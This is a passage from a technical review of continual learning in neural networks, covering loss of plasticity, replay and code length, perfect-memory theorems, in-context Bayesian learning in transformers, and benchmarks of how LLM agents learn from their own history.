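Training on the first task shrinks δ exponentially. Suppose δ starts at 1 radian, with η = 0.001, b = 16 and λ = 0.05. The expected number of separating inputs is about 690 after 100,000 updates on the first task, about 5 after 200,000, and only 0.0002 after 400,000. In a simulation with these settings and 400,000 updates, Zhao and colleagues ran SGD on the second task four times, and no separating input appeared in any run. An idealised learner that follows the exact average gradient would have escaped after about 34,000 updates.

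This is close to the worst case for regret. The stuck network has an expected loss of about 0.6 per item, compared with 0.2 when the units are separated, and the theorem shows that it can stay stuck for a time that grows exponentially as the step size shrinks. A network that starts from the same initial parameters but trains only on the second task succeeds quickly. However, the guarantee covers starting points with a total probability of just over one percent, and a result for two units doesn't establish how often larger networks get stuck this way.

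Weight decay causes the trap here, but it often helps in practice. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Models trained with more than the usual value of 0.1 learned the new tasks better. For one model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best results afterwards. So the setting that minimises loss on past data is not always the best one for learning from new data. Perhaps weight decay preserves plasticity by keeping weights small and reduces it by merging redundant units, and the network and task determine which effect is larger.

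Other remedies target the units directly. Kong (2026), in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, adds hidden units during training and removes dead ones at the start of each task. This preserved plasticity while keeping the network's size nearly constant. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) instead penalizes layers for stretching or squashing their inputs too unevenly, which can revive dead units.

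### Predicting plasticity

A reliable warning sign that a network is losing its ability to learn would help even if the cause were unknown. Many researchers use the *rank* of a network's features, which counts how many independent patterns its hidden units produce. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that rank can fail completely as a predictor. For example, a network's hidden units may distinguish 998 of 1,000 inputs but give no response to the other two. Its rank is close to the maximum, but if the new task uses only those two inputs and the output weights are zero, SGD makes no progress. Their alternative measures how strong and consistent the gradient is on the new task, so it requires labelled data from that task.

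*Local Redundancy* (Cheng, 2026) connects plasticity directly to regret. Its measure is the worst-case regret that the best forecaster would have against all the networks reachable by one small gradient step. This is the regret of the normalised maximum likelihood forecaster described earlier. Here a high value is desirable because it means one step can take the network to many different sets of predictions.

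Since this regret is too hard to compute, Cheng uses a lower bound, which is the average squared gradient on artificial images with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. This average equals the sum of the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix on those images. EWC uses the same diagonal, computed on old data, to decide which parameters to hold in place. A network whose predictions are sensitive to its parameters can therefore learn quickly, but new training can also easily overwrite what it has learned.

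In a test on 3,000 ImageNet tasks, Cheng's measure predicted future accuracy better than weight size or the share of dormant units. But after Cheng adjusted for the number of tasks already learned, the correlation between the measure and future accuracy was 0.089, so the measure explained less than one percent of the remaining variation.

### Learning that doesn't depend on the path

Exact Bayesian updating can't produce a warm-start gap, because the posterior is the same whether the images arrive in two halves or all at once. Ash and Adams note that if a network's initial parameters acted as a prior, starting from earlier training should always help. But a trained network is a single point in parameter space. It doesn't record the alternatives that were nearly as good, and gradient descent may be unable to reach them.

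An exact posterior keeps those alternatives. It includes networks with frozen or cloned units, but also networks with active, distinct units, whose weight can rise again with new data. An exact learner can still adapt slowly if its posterior has concentrated, as in the example of the shifted mean, but its speed depends only on its model, its prior and the data.

Continual backpropagation adds new hidden units to the network throughout SGD training, drawing them from the same distribution as the original units. This is somewhat like fixed share, which always keeps some weight on every predictor. No comparable regret bound follows, because the new units are random and become useful only after training by gradient descent.

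## Storing past data and training on it again

A learner that stores its stream can return to old data after later training has damaged what it knew. It can retrain from scratch on everything so far, or use *replay*, which mixes stored data into training on new data. The penalties and approximate posteriors described earlier are substitutes for data the learner no longer has. Total log loss is a useful measure for comparing these approaches because it doesn't depend on how the stream is divided into tasks. It equals the length of a code for the data.

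### Log loss as code length

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole stream into one factor per round:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability the learner gave to the item that came next, so the learner's total log loss is −ln p(y_1, …, y_T). By a basic result of information theory, some code transmits the stream using at most one bit more than −log₂ p(y_1, …, y_T). The sender and the receiver run identical copies of the learner. The sender encodes the first item using the learner's first forecast, the receiver decodes it, and both copies train on it and make the same forecast for the second. Statisticians call this a *prequential* code. The sender never transmits the learner's parameters, because the receiver's copy learns them from the same data.

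With exact Bayesian updating, predictor i has a weight before round t proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the stream so far. The forecast is therefore a ratio:

$$q(y_t)=\frac{\sum_i w_{i,0}\,p_i(y_1,\dots,y_t)}{\sum_i w_{i,0}\,p_i(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

When we multiply the forecasts for all rounds, each denominator cancels the numerator of the round before, leaving the sum of w_{i,0} p_i(y_1, …, y_T) over all predictors. This sum is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the whole stream averaged over the prior. For continuous parameters, the sum becomes an integral. An exact learner's code length is therefore minus the log of the marginal likelihood.

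In the earlier example with three coin models and ten tosses, the mixture's loss of 5.97 nats equals 8.6 bits. Writing down the tosses directly takes 10 bits. Naming the best of the three models and then encoding the tosses with it takes 1.6 + 7.2 = 8.8 bits.

The difference between two forecasters' code lengths is the regret of one against the other, so researchers can measure a network's regret even when no theorem bounds it.

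### Retraining or replaying

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how many bits it takes to send image labels when the sender and receiver both have the images. If all ten digits are equally likely, the 60,000 labels in MNIST take 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network first would take far more, since a million parameters at 32 bits each take 32 million bits.

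Blier and Ollivier's prequential code sends the labels in blocks. Before each new block, a network trains on all the labels sent so far, and its forecasts are then used to encode the block. They compared this with a code based on a variational posterior, a Gaussian with independent weights. The length of the variational code is the average log loss under the Gaussian plus the Gaussian's KL divergence from the prior, which is what variational continual learning minimises on its first task. On MNIST, the variational code took 22,200 bits (the paper's text gives 24,100) and the prequential code took 4,100. On CIFAR-10, the variational code took 89,000 bits and the prequential code took 45,300.

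This doesn't show that retraining beats exact Bayesian updating. The variational code is longer than the exact Bayesian one by the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the exact one. It may have been longer than the prequential code because the Gaussian was a poor approximation, or the exact code may be longer than the prequential one too. Nobody could compute the exact code, and Blier and Ollivier left the question open. Also, the variational code worked best with small networks, while the best prequential codes came from deeper ones trained with standard techniques such as data augmentation.

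Large networks predict badly when they have seen little data, which lengthens the code. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed 1,000 labels before its forecasts were better than giving every class equal probability, and 5,000 before its total loss was as low as that of equal probabilities. Switching between models during the stream, much as fixed share does, shortened the codes further.

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, replaced repeated retraining with replay. Their network predicts each small batch, trains on it, and then trains on old examples. To avoid holding all past data in memory, they use *replay streams*, which are several pointers into the data on disk. Each pointer reads the data in order and occasionally jumps back to the start. If it jumps with probability 1/t in round t, all past examples are equally likely to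 come up.

The table gives the best code lengths in thousands of nats. The ImageNet figure for retraining comes from earlier work by Bornschein and others.

| Data | Equal probabilities | Variational posterior | Retraining from scratch | Replay | Arithmetic operations for replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 138 | 15.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 61.7 | 31.4 | 22.1 | 5.9 × 10¹⁵ |
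| CIFAR-100 | 230 | – | – | 87.0 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| ImageNet | 8,850 | – | 3,320 | 1,930 | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ |

Replay alone doesn't explain the improvement over the older results, because Bornschein and colleagues also used better training techniques. Without three of these techniques, their code for CIFAR-10 took 32,400 nats, slightly more than Blier and Ollivier's. Their own test of the methods against each other is a fairer comparison. They ran each method 250 times (100 on ImageNet) with random settings and a wide range of computing budgets, and replay gave the shortest codes at nearly every budget. Replay also took an amount of computation comparable to ordinary training. On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet trained with replay used 8.5 × 10¹⁷ operations and had a test error of 29.1 percent, compared with 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations and 28.7 percent for ordinary training on the full dataset.

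The researchers picked the best of 250 runs in hindsight. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) points out that a full code length also includes a description of the learner, with its architecture, optimiser and settings. But if the sender and receiver both have the list of runs, identifying the chosen one adds only ln 250, or about 5.5 nats, to the code length, as in the mixture bound for a finite list.

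The exception was CIFAR-100 at the largest budgets, where retraining from scratch worked better. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the cause is the warm-start effect that Ash and Adams described. Replaying old data doesn't restore a network's ability to learn from them.

Limiting the number of stored examples made the codes much longer. Keeping the most recent examples worked better than keeping a random sample of the whole past, even though the images came in random order, so recent ones were no more relevant. With random sampling, some examples never enter the store, so the network never trains on them a second time.

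Total log loss can also differ between networks that do equally well on a final test. Bornschein and colleagues made colour images from three overlaid digits, where the label always matched the red one. After training on 100,000 images, networks that saw only the red channel did no better on held-out images than networks that saw all three. But their total log loss was about 300 nats lower, because they didn't have to learn to ignore the other two digits.

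Code length also gives an estimate of how much a network has learned. Blier and Ollivier subtract the final network's loss on the same data from the prequential code length. The result is the learner's regret against its own final parameters, and they interpret it as the information about the data that those parameters contain. On a stream from a fixed source, this regret is roughly the area under the loss curve above the final loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same quantity but acknowledges that the estimate isn't rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) partly supports the interpretation by proving that this regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, measured against the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm produces on those inputs. The bound can be loose, because a network that forgets and relearns the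 same material adds to its regret without ending up with more information.

### When perfect memory is necessary

Storing everything takes a lot of memory, but Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, argue that a learner cannot in general avoid forgetting without it. They start with a criterion for whether parameters are good enough on a task, for example that every prediction is within ε of its target. After each task, an optimal learner's parameters must satisfy the criterion on all tasks so far, for every sequence of tasks from some permitted set. The learner must also treat two tasks identically if the same parameters solve both. If this definition is taken literally, no learner can be optimal when some permitted tasks contradict each other. The proofs rely on a more workable version, in which the learner finds suitable parameters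 if there are any and detects when there are none.

A small example shows why this takes so much memory. Suppose there are eight candidate predictors and each task can rule out any of them. After a few tasks, the surviving candidates could form any of 256 sets. Any two of these sets differ in at least one candidate. If only that candidate solves the next task, the learner must succeed when the candidate has survived and report failure when it has not, so its memory has to distinguish all 256 sets. Storing the surviving set therefore takes 8 bits, while naming one good predictor takes only 3. With N candidates, storing the set takes N bits.

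Knoblauch and colleagues say that a learner has *perfect memory* if it can reconstruct at least one member of every group of equivalent predictors that is still viable. Their theorem assumes that some finite series of tasks can single out any such group. It also assumes that the learner's record contains no predictor that earlier tasks have ruled out, and that the learner never readmits one.

Perfect memory doesn't always require storing the old data. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean and the precision matrix determine the posterior weight of every possible θ, however long the stream. A summary like this is called a *sufficient statistic*. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024) cites a classical theorem that only one type of model, the *exponential family*, has a sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as data accumulate. This family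 includes Gaussians and coin tosses. *Operations for Learning with Graphical Models* adds the condition that all probabilities are positive. Measurements spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum violate this condition, and the largest one so far is a sufficient statistic even though the model isn't in the exponential family.

*Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* concludes that a neural network without a growing memory must forget. Strictly speaking, a fixed-size table of the posterior weight of every setting of a finite-precision network would also avoid forgetting, but it would be far too large to store, given the number of settings counted earlier.

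How much the learner must store also depends on its goal. A fixed-size summary is enough to minimise total squared error in linear regression, because a sum of quadratic functions is another quadratic function. Knoblauch and colleagues instead require a small error on every task separately. If each task's average squared error must stay below a limit, each task confines the weights to an ellipsoid, and describing the overlap of these ellipsoids generally takes more memory as tasks accumulate.

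Their other main theorem is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. It applies if the set of parameters that solve a task can be any *polytope*, which is a shape with flat sides. Their example is a linear model whose predictions must all be within ε of the targets.

This example doesn't seem to support the theorem, because finding a point where such polytopes overlap is a linear programming problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. The proof cites hardness results for a different problem, computing all the corners or faces of the overlap. Neural networks are a better example, because fitting even a single dataset is NP-hard in the worst case. But a learner with all the data at once would face the same difficulty, so the difficulty doesn't come from receiving the data as a stream.

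Knoblauch and colleagues use the memory theorem to explain why replay and coresets have often outperformed penalties on parameter changes. Their explanation is plausible, but the theorem is about perfect success on worst-case tasks, and a store of a few hundred images doesn't meet that standard either.

### Shuffled data and data in blocks

Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text, and use much of it only once. Van de Ven and colleagues note that "online" continual learning usually means this kind of single pass. Training a language model this way seldom causes catastrophic forgetting, however, because developers shuffle the text first. Chan's slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, describe stationary, shuffled data as the standard setting for machine learning.

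Suppose one document in 1,000 is about chemistry and each batch contains 1,000 documents. If the documents are in random order, a batch contains one chemistry document on average, and the chance that 20 batches in a row contain none is about two in a billion. New chemistry documents therefore keep refreshing what the network learned from earlier ones. If the developers sorted the documents by subject, the network would see all the chemistry in one stretch and might then train on other subjects for weeks.

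A single pass also makes the loss on each batch, measured before the update, a loss on unseen text. These losses add up to the code length of the whole training set.

Shuffling doesn't prevent forgetting if the network trains on each block of data until it fits the block perfectly. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) divided the photographs of CIFAR-100 into ten blocks. A network trained on all the photographs at once reached 73.7 percent accuracy. With ten different classes in each block, a strong replay method with 2,000 stored images reached 53.0 percent. With the same mixture of all 100 classes in every block, the same method reached 63.4 percent. Half of the drop from 73.7 to 53.0 percent therefore occurred without any change of task. On Tiny ImageNet, the share was 47 percent.

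Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to about 45 percent with 50 blocks of 1,000 images. Specialised methods, including elastic weight consolidation, did no better than plain SGD, except for some replay methods when the blocks were no larger than their store of 500 images. After training on a block, the network classified all the block's images correctly, but its accuracy on them soon fell to about the same level as on images it had never seen.

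Lee and Storkey attribute the lower final accuracy to this forgetting, since the network had fit the blocks. The warm-start effect could also contribute. But test accuracy kept rising from block to block, so the network forgot the details of individual images but kept some of what it had learned from them.

In Bayesian linear regression, the final predictor is the same however the data are divided into blocks. Ordinary least squares, fitted to each block in turn, keeps only the solution for the last block. Lee and Storkey show that averaging the solutions from all blocks comes close to the Bayesian answer if each block is large. This works because the Bayesian method gives more weight to blocks with more informative inputs, and large random blocks are about equally informative.

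No such proof exists for neural networks, but averaging their parameters after each block also helped. With the smallest blocks tested, it raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy was still well below that of training on all the data at once.

### How much replay language models need

Forgetting becomes a problem for language models in *continued pretraining*, when developers train a finished model on newer or more specialised text. *TiC-LM* (2025) simulates this with successive snapshots of the web. Models trained only on new snapshots forgot much of the older ones. With replay and a suitable schedule of step sizes, continued training was competitive with retraining from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation.

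Researchers have not agreed on how much past data to replay. *DACP* (2025), which adapted models to summarise phone conversations, used 25 billion tokens of general web text as replay alongside 25 billion tokens from the new domain. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that models forget most, and benefit most from replay, when the new text differs greatly from their earlier training data.

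Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the amount vary during training. They give each candidate document x a score:

$$\text{new text: }\;\ell_{\text{now}}(x)-\ell_{\text{specialist}}(x)\qquad\quad \text{old text: }\;\ell_{\text{now}}(x)-\ell_{\text{original}}(x)$$

The first score compares the model with a specialist trained only on the new text, so it estimates how much the model can still learn from x. The second compares the model with the original model, so it measures how much the model has forgotten about x. At each step, the method takes an equal number of new and old documents and trains on the half with the highest scores. At first, all the old documents score zero, so the model trains mostly on new text, but it replays more old documents as it starts to forget them.

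Thede and colleagues adapted a 12-billion-parameter model to legal text. Its loss on general text rose by 0.125 with a fixed 10 percent of replay but by only 0.071 with replay on demand, and it learned the legal text equally well either way. When they adapted the same model to German, replay on demand took up 24 percent of training. The model forgot about as little as with a fixed share of 32 percent and learned more German. However, the method first has to train the specialist to convergence, and it scores twice as many documents as it trains on. The comparison matched training tokens but not total computation.

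Replay can also help a model learn the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mixed general web text into training on a target task. This helped as much as having 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. The general text contained almost no code, which may explain the smaller gain there.

Developers often lack the original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled text from it. They then penalised the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the new model's on that text. This is the output-matching penalty described earlier, with generated inputs instead of stored ones. The method nearly eliminated forgetting both when they trained a 205-million-parameter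 model on mathematics and when they trained a 1-billion-parameter chat model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

In the Verilog experiment, matching predictions worked equally well on replay text from another model's training data. Ordinary training on this text caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second new kind of text.

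According to Chan's slides, catastrophic forgetting is less of an issue now because large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks, and because developers can replay earlier data and use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). LoRA freezes a model's parameters and trains only a small correction to each of several weight matrices. The evidence is strongest for replay.

Larger models do better, but how much better depends on how much they have already learned. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish, with replay. After 20 tokens of earlier training per parameter, it learned Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. They cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which for this model comes to at most 3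 megabytes, and replay can't help a network keep more than it can store. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models did better but replay remained valuable.

The evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed at best. In the mathematics experiment, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. This was a single test with a small model and one step size, but it shows that training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

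Chan calls the current solutions incomplete because most of them handle one update and don't accumulate knowledge over many. Self-generated replay could have this problem too. A frozen copy can only generate what the model has retained, so anything lost in one round may be missing from the replay data in all later ones. Marek and colleagues found no such loss over four tasks, but the tasks were simple exercises with three-digit numbers, and the model had only 2 million parameters.

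## Language models that learn within their context

A neural network can learn from a stream without changing its weights if it takes the earlier part of the stream as input. Most language models are *transformers*, which forecast the next token from all the tokens in their *context*, the text they have received so far. If the context lists 50 coin tosses with 40 heads, a good model will forecast heads with a probability of roughly 0.8, even though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

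Because the weights stay fixed, new data can't overwrite anything stored in them. Deleting the context restores the original model exactly, but it also erases everything the model learned from the stream.

### Why training leads towards Bayesian updating

Nobody programs a transformer to apply Bayes' rule. But Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training can lead there anyway. Suppose each training sequence comes from its own source θ, drawn from a prior p(θ). Given the start of a sequence, the next item then has the distribution

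$$q_B(y_t\mid \text{past})=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid\text{past})\;p(y_t\mid\theta,\text{past})$$

This is the exact Bayesian forecast. For any other forecaster q, the expected log loss in round t is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(y_t\mid\text{past})\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q_B(y_t\mid\text{past})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_B\,\Vert\,q)\big]$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two forecasts agree. Exact Bayesian updating therefore has the lowest expected loss, and lowering the network's expected loss brings its forecasts closer to the Bayesian ones on average.

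Suppose that half of 1,000 training sequences come from a coin with a heads probability of 0.2 and the other half from a coin with a heads probability of 0.8. On average, 20 sequences from the first coin and 320 from the second begin with two heads. Of these 340 sequences, 260 continue with a third head, so the forecast with the lowest loss after two heads is 260/340, or about 0.76. Bayes' rule gives the same number because each coin's share of the 340 sequences equals its posterior probability after two heads. The network therefore only has to match the frequencies in its training data to make the Bayesian forecast.

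If all coin biases are equally likely, then after h heads in n tosses the best forecast for the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The network has to learn to count heads and tosses and compute this fraction. Statisticians call such inference *amortised*, because the network does most of the computation once, during training, and then needs only one pass to make a forecast for a new sequence.

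*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, by Tim Genewein and colleagues, lists two conditions for a network to learn to forecast like the Bayesian mixture. Some setting of the weights must represent the mixture, and training must find that setting. Even then, the network has a weaker guarantee than the mixture. The mixture's regret bound holds on every stream, while training controls the network's excess loss only on average over the training distribution. A context that occurs in one of a billion training sequences hardly affects that average, so the network's forecasts there can be very poor.

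Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning in language models is also implicit Bayesian inference, with a hidden variable behind each document. Genewein and colleagues point out that this work didn't compare a network with an algorithm known to be optimal. Researchers can make that comparison only if they choose the data sources themselves.

### Comparisons with exact posteriors

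*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that trained networks behaved like exact Bayesian learners on simple prediction and betting tasks. Genewein and colleagues then tested networks on streams of 256 coin tosses in which the coin's bias changed at times the networks couldn't observe. They drew these times from priors for which exact Bayesian algorithms exist.

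The best networks came close to the exact algorithms' loss. With one of the priors, every network matched that loss almost exactly, whatever its architecture and initial weights. When the bias changed at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a forecaster that knew when each change occurred. The networks learned their assumptions about switching from the training data, whereas someone has to choose those assumptions for fixed share.

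The networks did less well outside their training conditions. On streams of up to 4,096 tosses, every architecture's extra loss relative to the exact algorithm grew with length. On a different estimation problem, *Universal priors* (2026) found that a transformer given longer inputs than it was trained on behaved like a Bayesian learner that raises the likelihood to a power, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy for misspecification.

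Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested whether transformers also share the exact learner's failures. In their main experiments, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values, and each value changed over time according to its own 8-by-8 table of probabilities. A learner that knows this structure only has to estimate these two tables instead of one 64-by-64 table. Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the symbols' labels, which made the assumed structure wrong. After 1,024 symbols, the exact learner still lost 2.30 bits per symbol more than a forecaster that knew the source, and the transformer lost 2.31 more. A longer context wouldn't have helped, because no source in the learner's model class fits the shuffled data.

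In another test, both tables changed after 256 symbols, which had never happened during training. The exact learner kept averaging old and new data, like Kessler and colleagues' learner with the shifted mean, and the transformer's loss stayed close to the exact learner's. At symbol 1,024, the transformer's loss was still 0.35 bits per symbol higher than it would have been without the change. The transformer adapted slowly here because it had learned its training distribution well.

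Transformers have more difficulty with structure that they must discover anew in each sequence. Feder and Urbanke tested this with 16 symbols, changing which symbols were paired from one sequence to the next. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian learner that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training came within 0.003 bits per symbol of the exact Bayesian learner after 1,024 symbols. The largest model in these experiments had only 26 million parameters.

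The number of different sources in training also matters. Suppose a transformer trains only on M regression tasks drawn from a continuous prior. The exact learner for this training distribution *memorises*, meaning it gives all its weight to those M tasks. A learner that *generalises* uses the continuous prior instead, and does better on new tasks. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, found out which prior a transformer had learned by having it generate sequences from an empty context. They fitted a regression to each sequence and looked at the distribution of the results.

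When trained on eight tasks, the network had a prior concentrated near those eight. With many tasks, its posterior was closer to that of the generalising learner, although memorising would still have given a lower expected training loss. With 32 tasks, the network first generalised and then memorised, so further training brought it closer to optimal on its training distribution but made it worse on new tasks. When Aswadi and colleagues gave the network trained on eight tasks a context from a new task, its posterior matched neither the memorising learner's nor the generalising learner's. They don't know whether the network's posterior really differed from both or the sampling method failed.

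### The martingale test

For ordinary text, nobody can write down the true posterior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that tests on natural language therefore can't distinguish Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts. But some properties of Bayesian forecasts don't depend on the prior, so researchers can still test those.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which also underlies Sanati and colleagues' definition of forgetting. Suppose a model has data from 50 patients in a clinical trial, and the order of the patients doesn't matter. The model can forecast another patient's outcome directly, or it can first generate outcomes for other unobserved patients and add them to its context. The martingale property requires the two forecasts to agree on average.

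Researchers gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of coin tosses, Gaussian measurements or patient records to continue, and tested whether the continuations behaved like those of a Bayesian model. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed this test when generating 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. Deviations were more frequent when the models generated 100. On Gaussian data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. In some models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with additional data than it should have.

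Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. Their conclusion is right for exact updating, but the test can magnify small errors. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong at least once in 22 percent of 25-step continuations and 63 percent of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues mention this problem and mostly used short continuations because of it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, which may have distorted their forecasts.

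Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, instead measured how much log loss the deviations cost. An exact learner ignores the order of coin tosses, while a transformer's forecast may depend on it. For data drawn from the Bayesian model, the average cost of using a single order is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{order}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_B\Vert q_{\text{order}})\big]=\mathrm{KL}(q_B\Vert \bar q)+\text{cost of not averaging}$$

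where q̄ is the model's forecast averaged over orders. If the exact forecast is 0.7 and the model forecasts 0.6 for one order and 0.8 for another, the averaged forecast is perfect, but using a single order costs 0.036 bits on average.

After 256 coin tosses, the open-weight language model Qwen2.5 had a higher loss than exact updating, by 0.020 bits per toss in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 bits in the 14-billion-parameter version. The researchers had mixed 1 percent of a uniform forecast into the model's forecasts. With four possible symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. On number sequences that followed a linear regression, the smaller model's extra loss fell from 0.39 bits after 25 examples to 0.13 after 100.

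These losses are small for a single forecast, but they would matter on a long stream. If the smaller model kept losing 0.02 bits per toss, it would lose 20 bits over 1,000 tosses. The exact learner's total regret against the best fixed coin is at most about 6 bits over the same tosses, and it grows only logarithmically. Forecasts can also depend substantially on order even when the average loss is small. In the example above, they could vary by about 7 percentage points in either direction and still lose only 0.02 bits.

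### Learning on the job

Coin tosses have a known best forecast, but a model working in an unfamiliar database or codebase has to discover much more complicated regularities. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this in six domains: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names and inconsistent price formats, and it scores higher if it needs fewer queries. The tables and formats change halfway through.

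To separate learning from general ability, the benchmark runs every system twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start on each item. If r stands for the average reward, the normalised *gain* is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{with history}}-r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-r_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that scores 0.2 without its history and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25 percent. The gain compares the system with the same system without memory, so it doesn't measure how close the system is to the best possible learner. Even an exact Bayesian learner might fall well short of 100 percent, since the maximum in the sales task requires perfect forecasts.

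The table gives the average gain over the six domains for seven of the twelve systems. "Full history" means the model keeps everything in its context. The model writes its own notes when it has a notepad. Mem0 extracts and retrieves individual memories, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code is a coding agent that summarises its history when the history gets too long.

| System | Model | Gain (%) | Cost of a full run ($) |
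|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history did best, and most dedicated memory systems did worse than keeping everything. Mem0 was an exception, tying with the full history when both used GPT-5.4. How much history helped varied widely between domains. It helped a great deal in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all in the disease studies. It can also do harm, as in poker, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad earned a total reward of 115, compared with 317 for the same system without any history.

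Some agents gave too much weight to the latest feedback. One agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York and forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. After the next round of feedback, it forecast that sales would grow from 321 to 580. Other agents kept early wrong assumptions about a task even when feedback contradicted them. Changing how fast all agents discount old evidence wouldn't fix both problems, because the first kind should discount it more slowly and the second faster. An agent can also fail to use what it has stored. In the 15th disease study, one agent had relevant evidence from earlier studies but submitted the same estimate for 28 of 36 patient groups.

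*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a way to measure the second problem in a model's reasoning. A Bayesian learner's initial belief can't predict which way that belief will change, so the score tests whether a model's initial beliefs predict its later revisions.

### Results with later models

The models in these tests are no longer the newest. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original twelve systems. The leaderboard's figures differ somewhat from the paper's. With GPT-5.4, the leaderboard shows a gain of 22.4 percent for Mem0 and 18.9 percent for the full history, so the evidence that a full history beats every memory system is weak.

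Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests newer models on a different task, in which an agent plays an obscure board game ten times and can take notes. The agent's score is the better of its last two games, out of 21 objectives. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing this score with the score from a two-game run. In July 2026, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models reached two or three more. Newer models can therefore learn from experience through their notes, at least in this game, though extending runs to 18 games had little effect.

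GPT-6 Astra raised average scores above the median human player's, and leading models now occasionally match the best human. High scores alone aren't evidence of learning, though, because a stronger model may play better from the start.

### When the context is full

When an agent approaches the maximum length of its context, software usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. Like an approximate posterior, the summary can lose information permanently. In a codebase, for example, nobody knows in advance which details will matter. External auditors of Epoch AI's benchmark found that agents' notes were often contradictory and full of irrelevant anecdotes.

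But keeping more text isn't always better. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction began at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its context, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An exact learner with a correct model can't expect to benefit from discarding data, so GPT-5.5 presumably wasn't making good use of a very long context.

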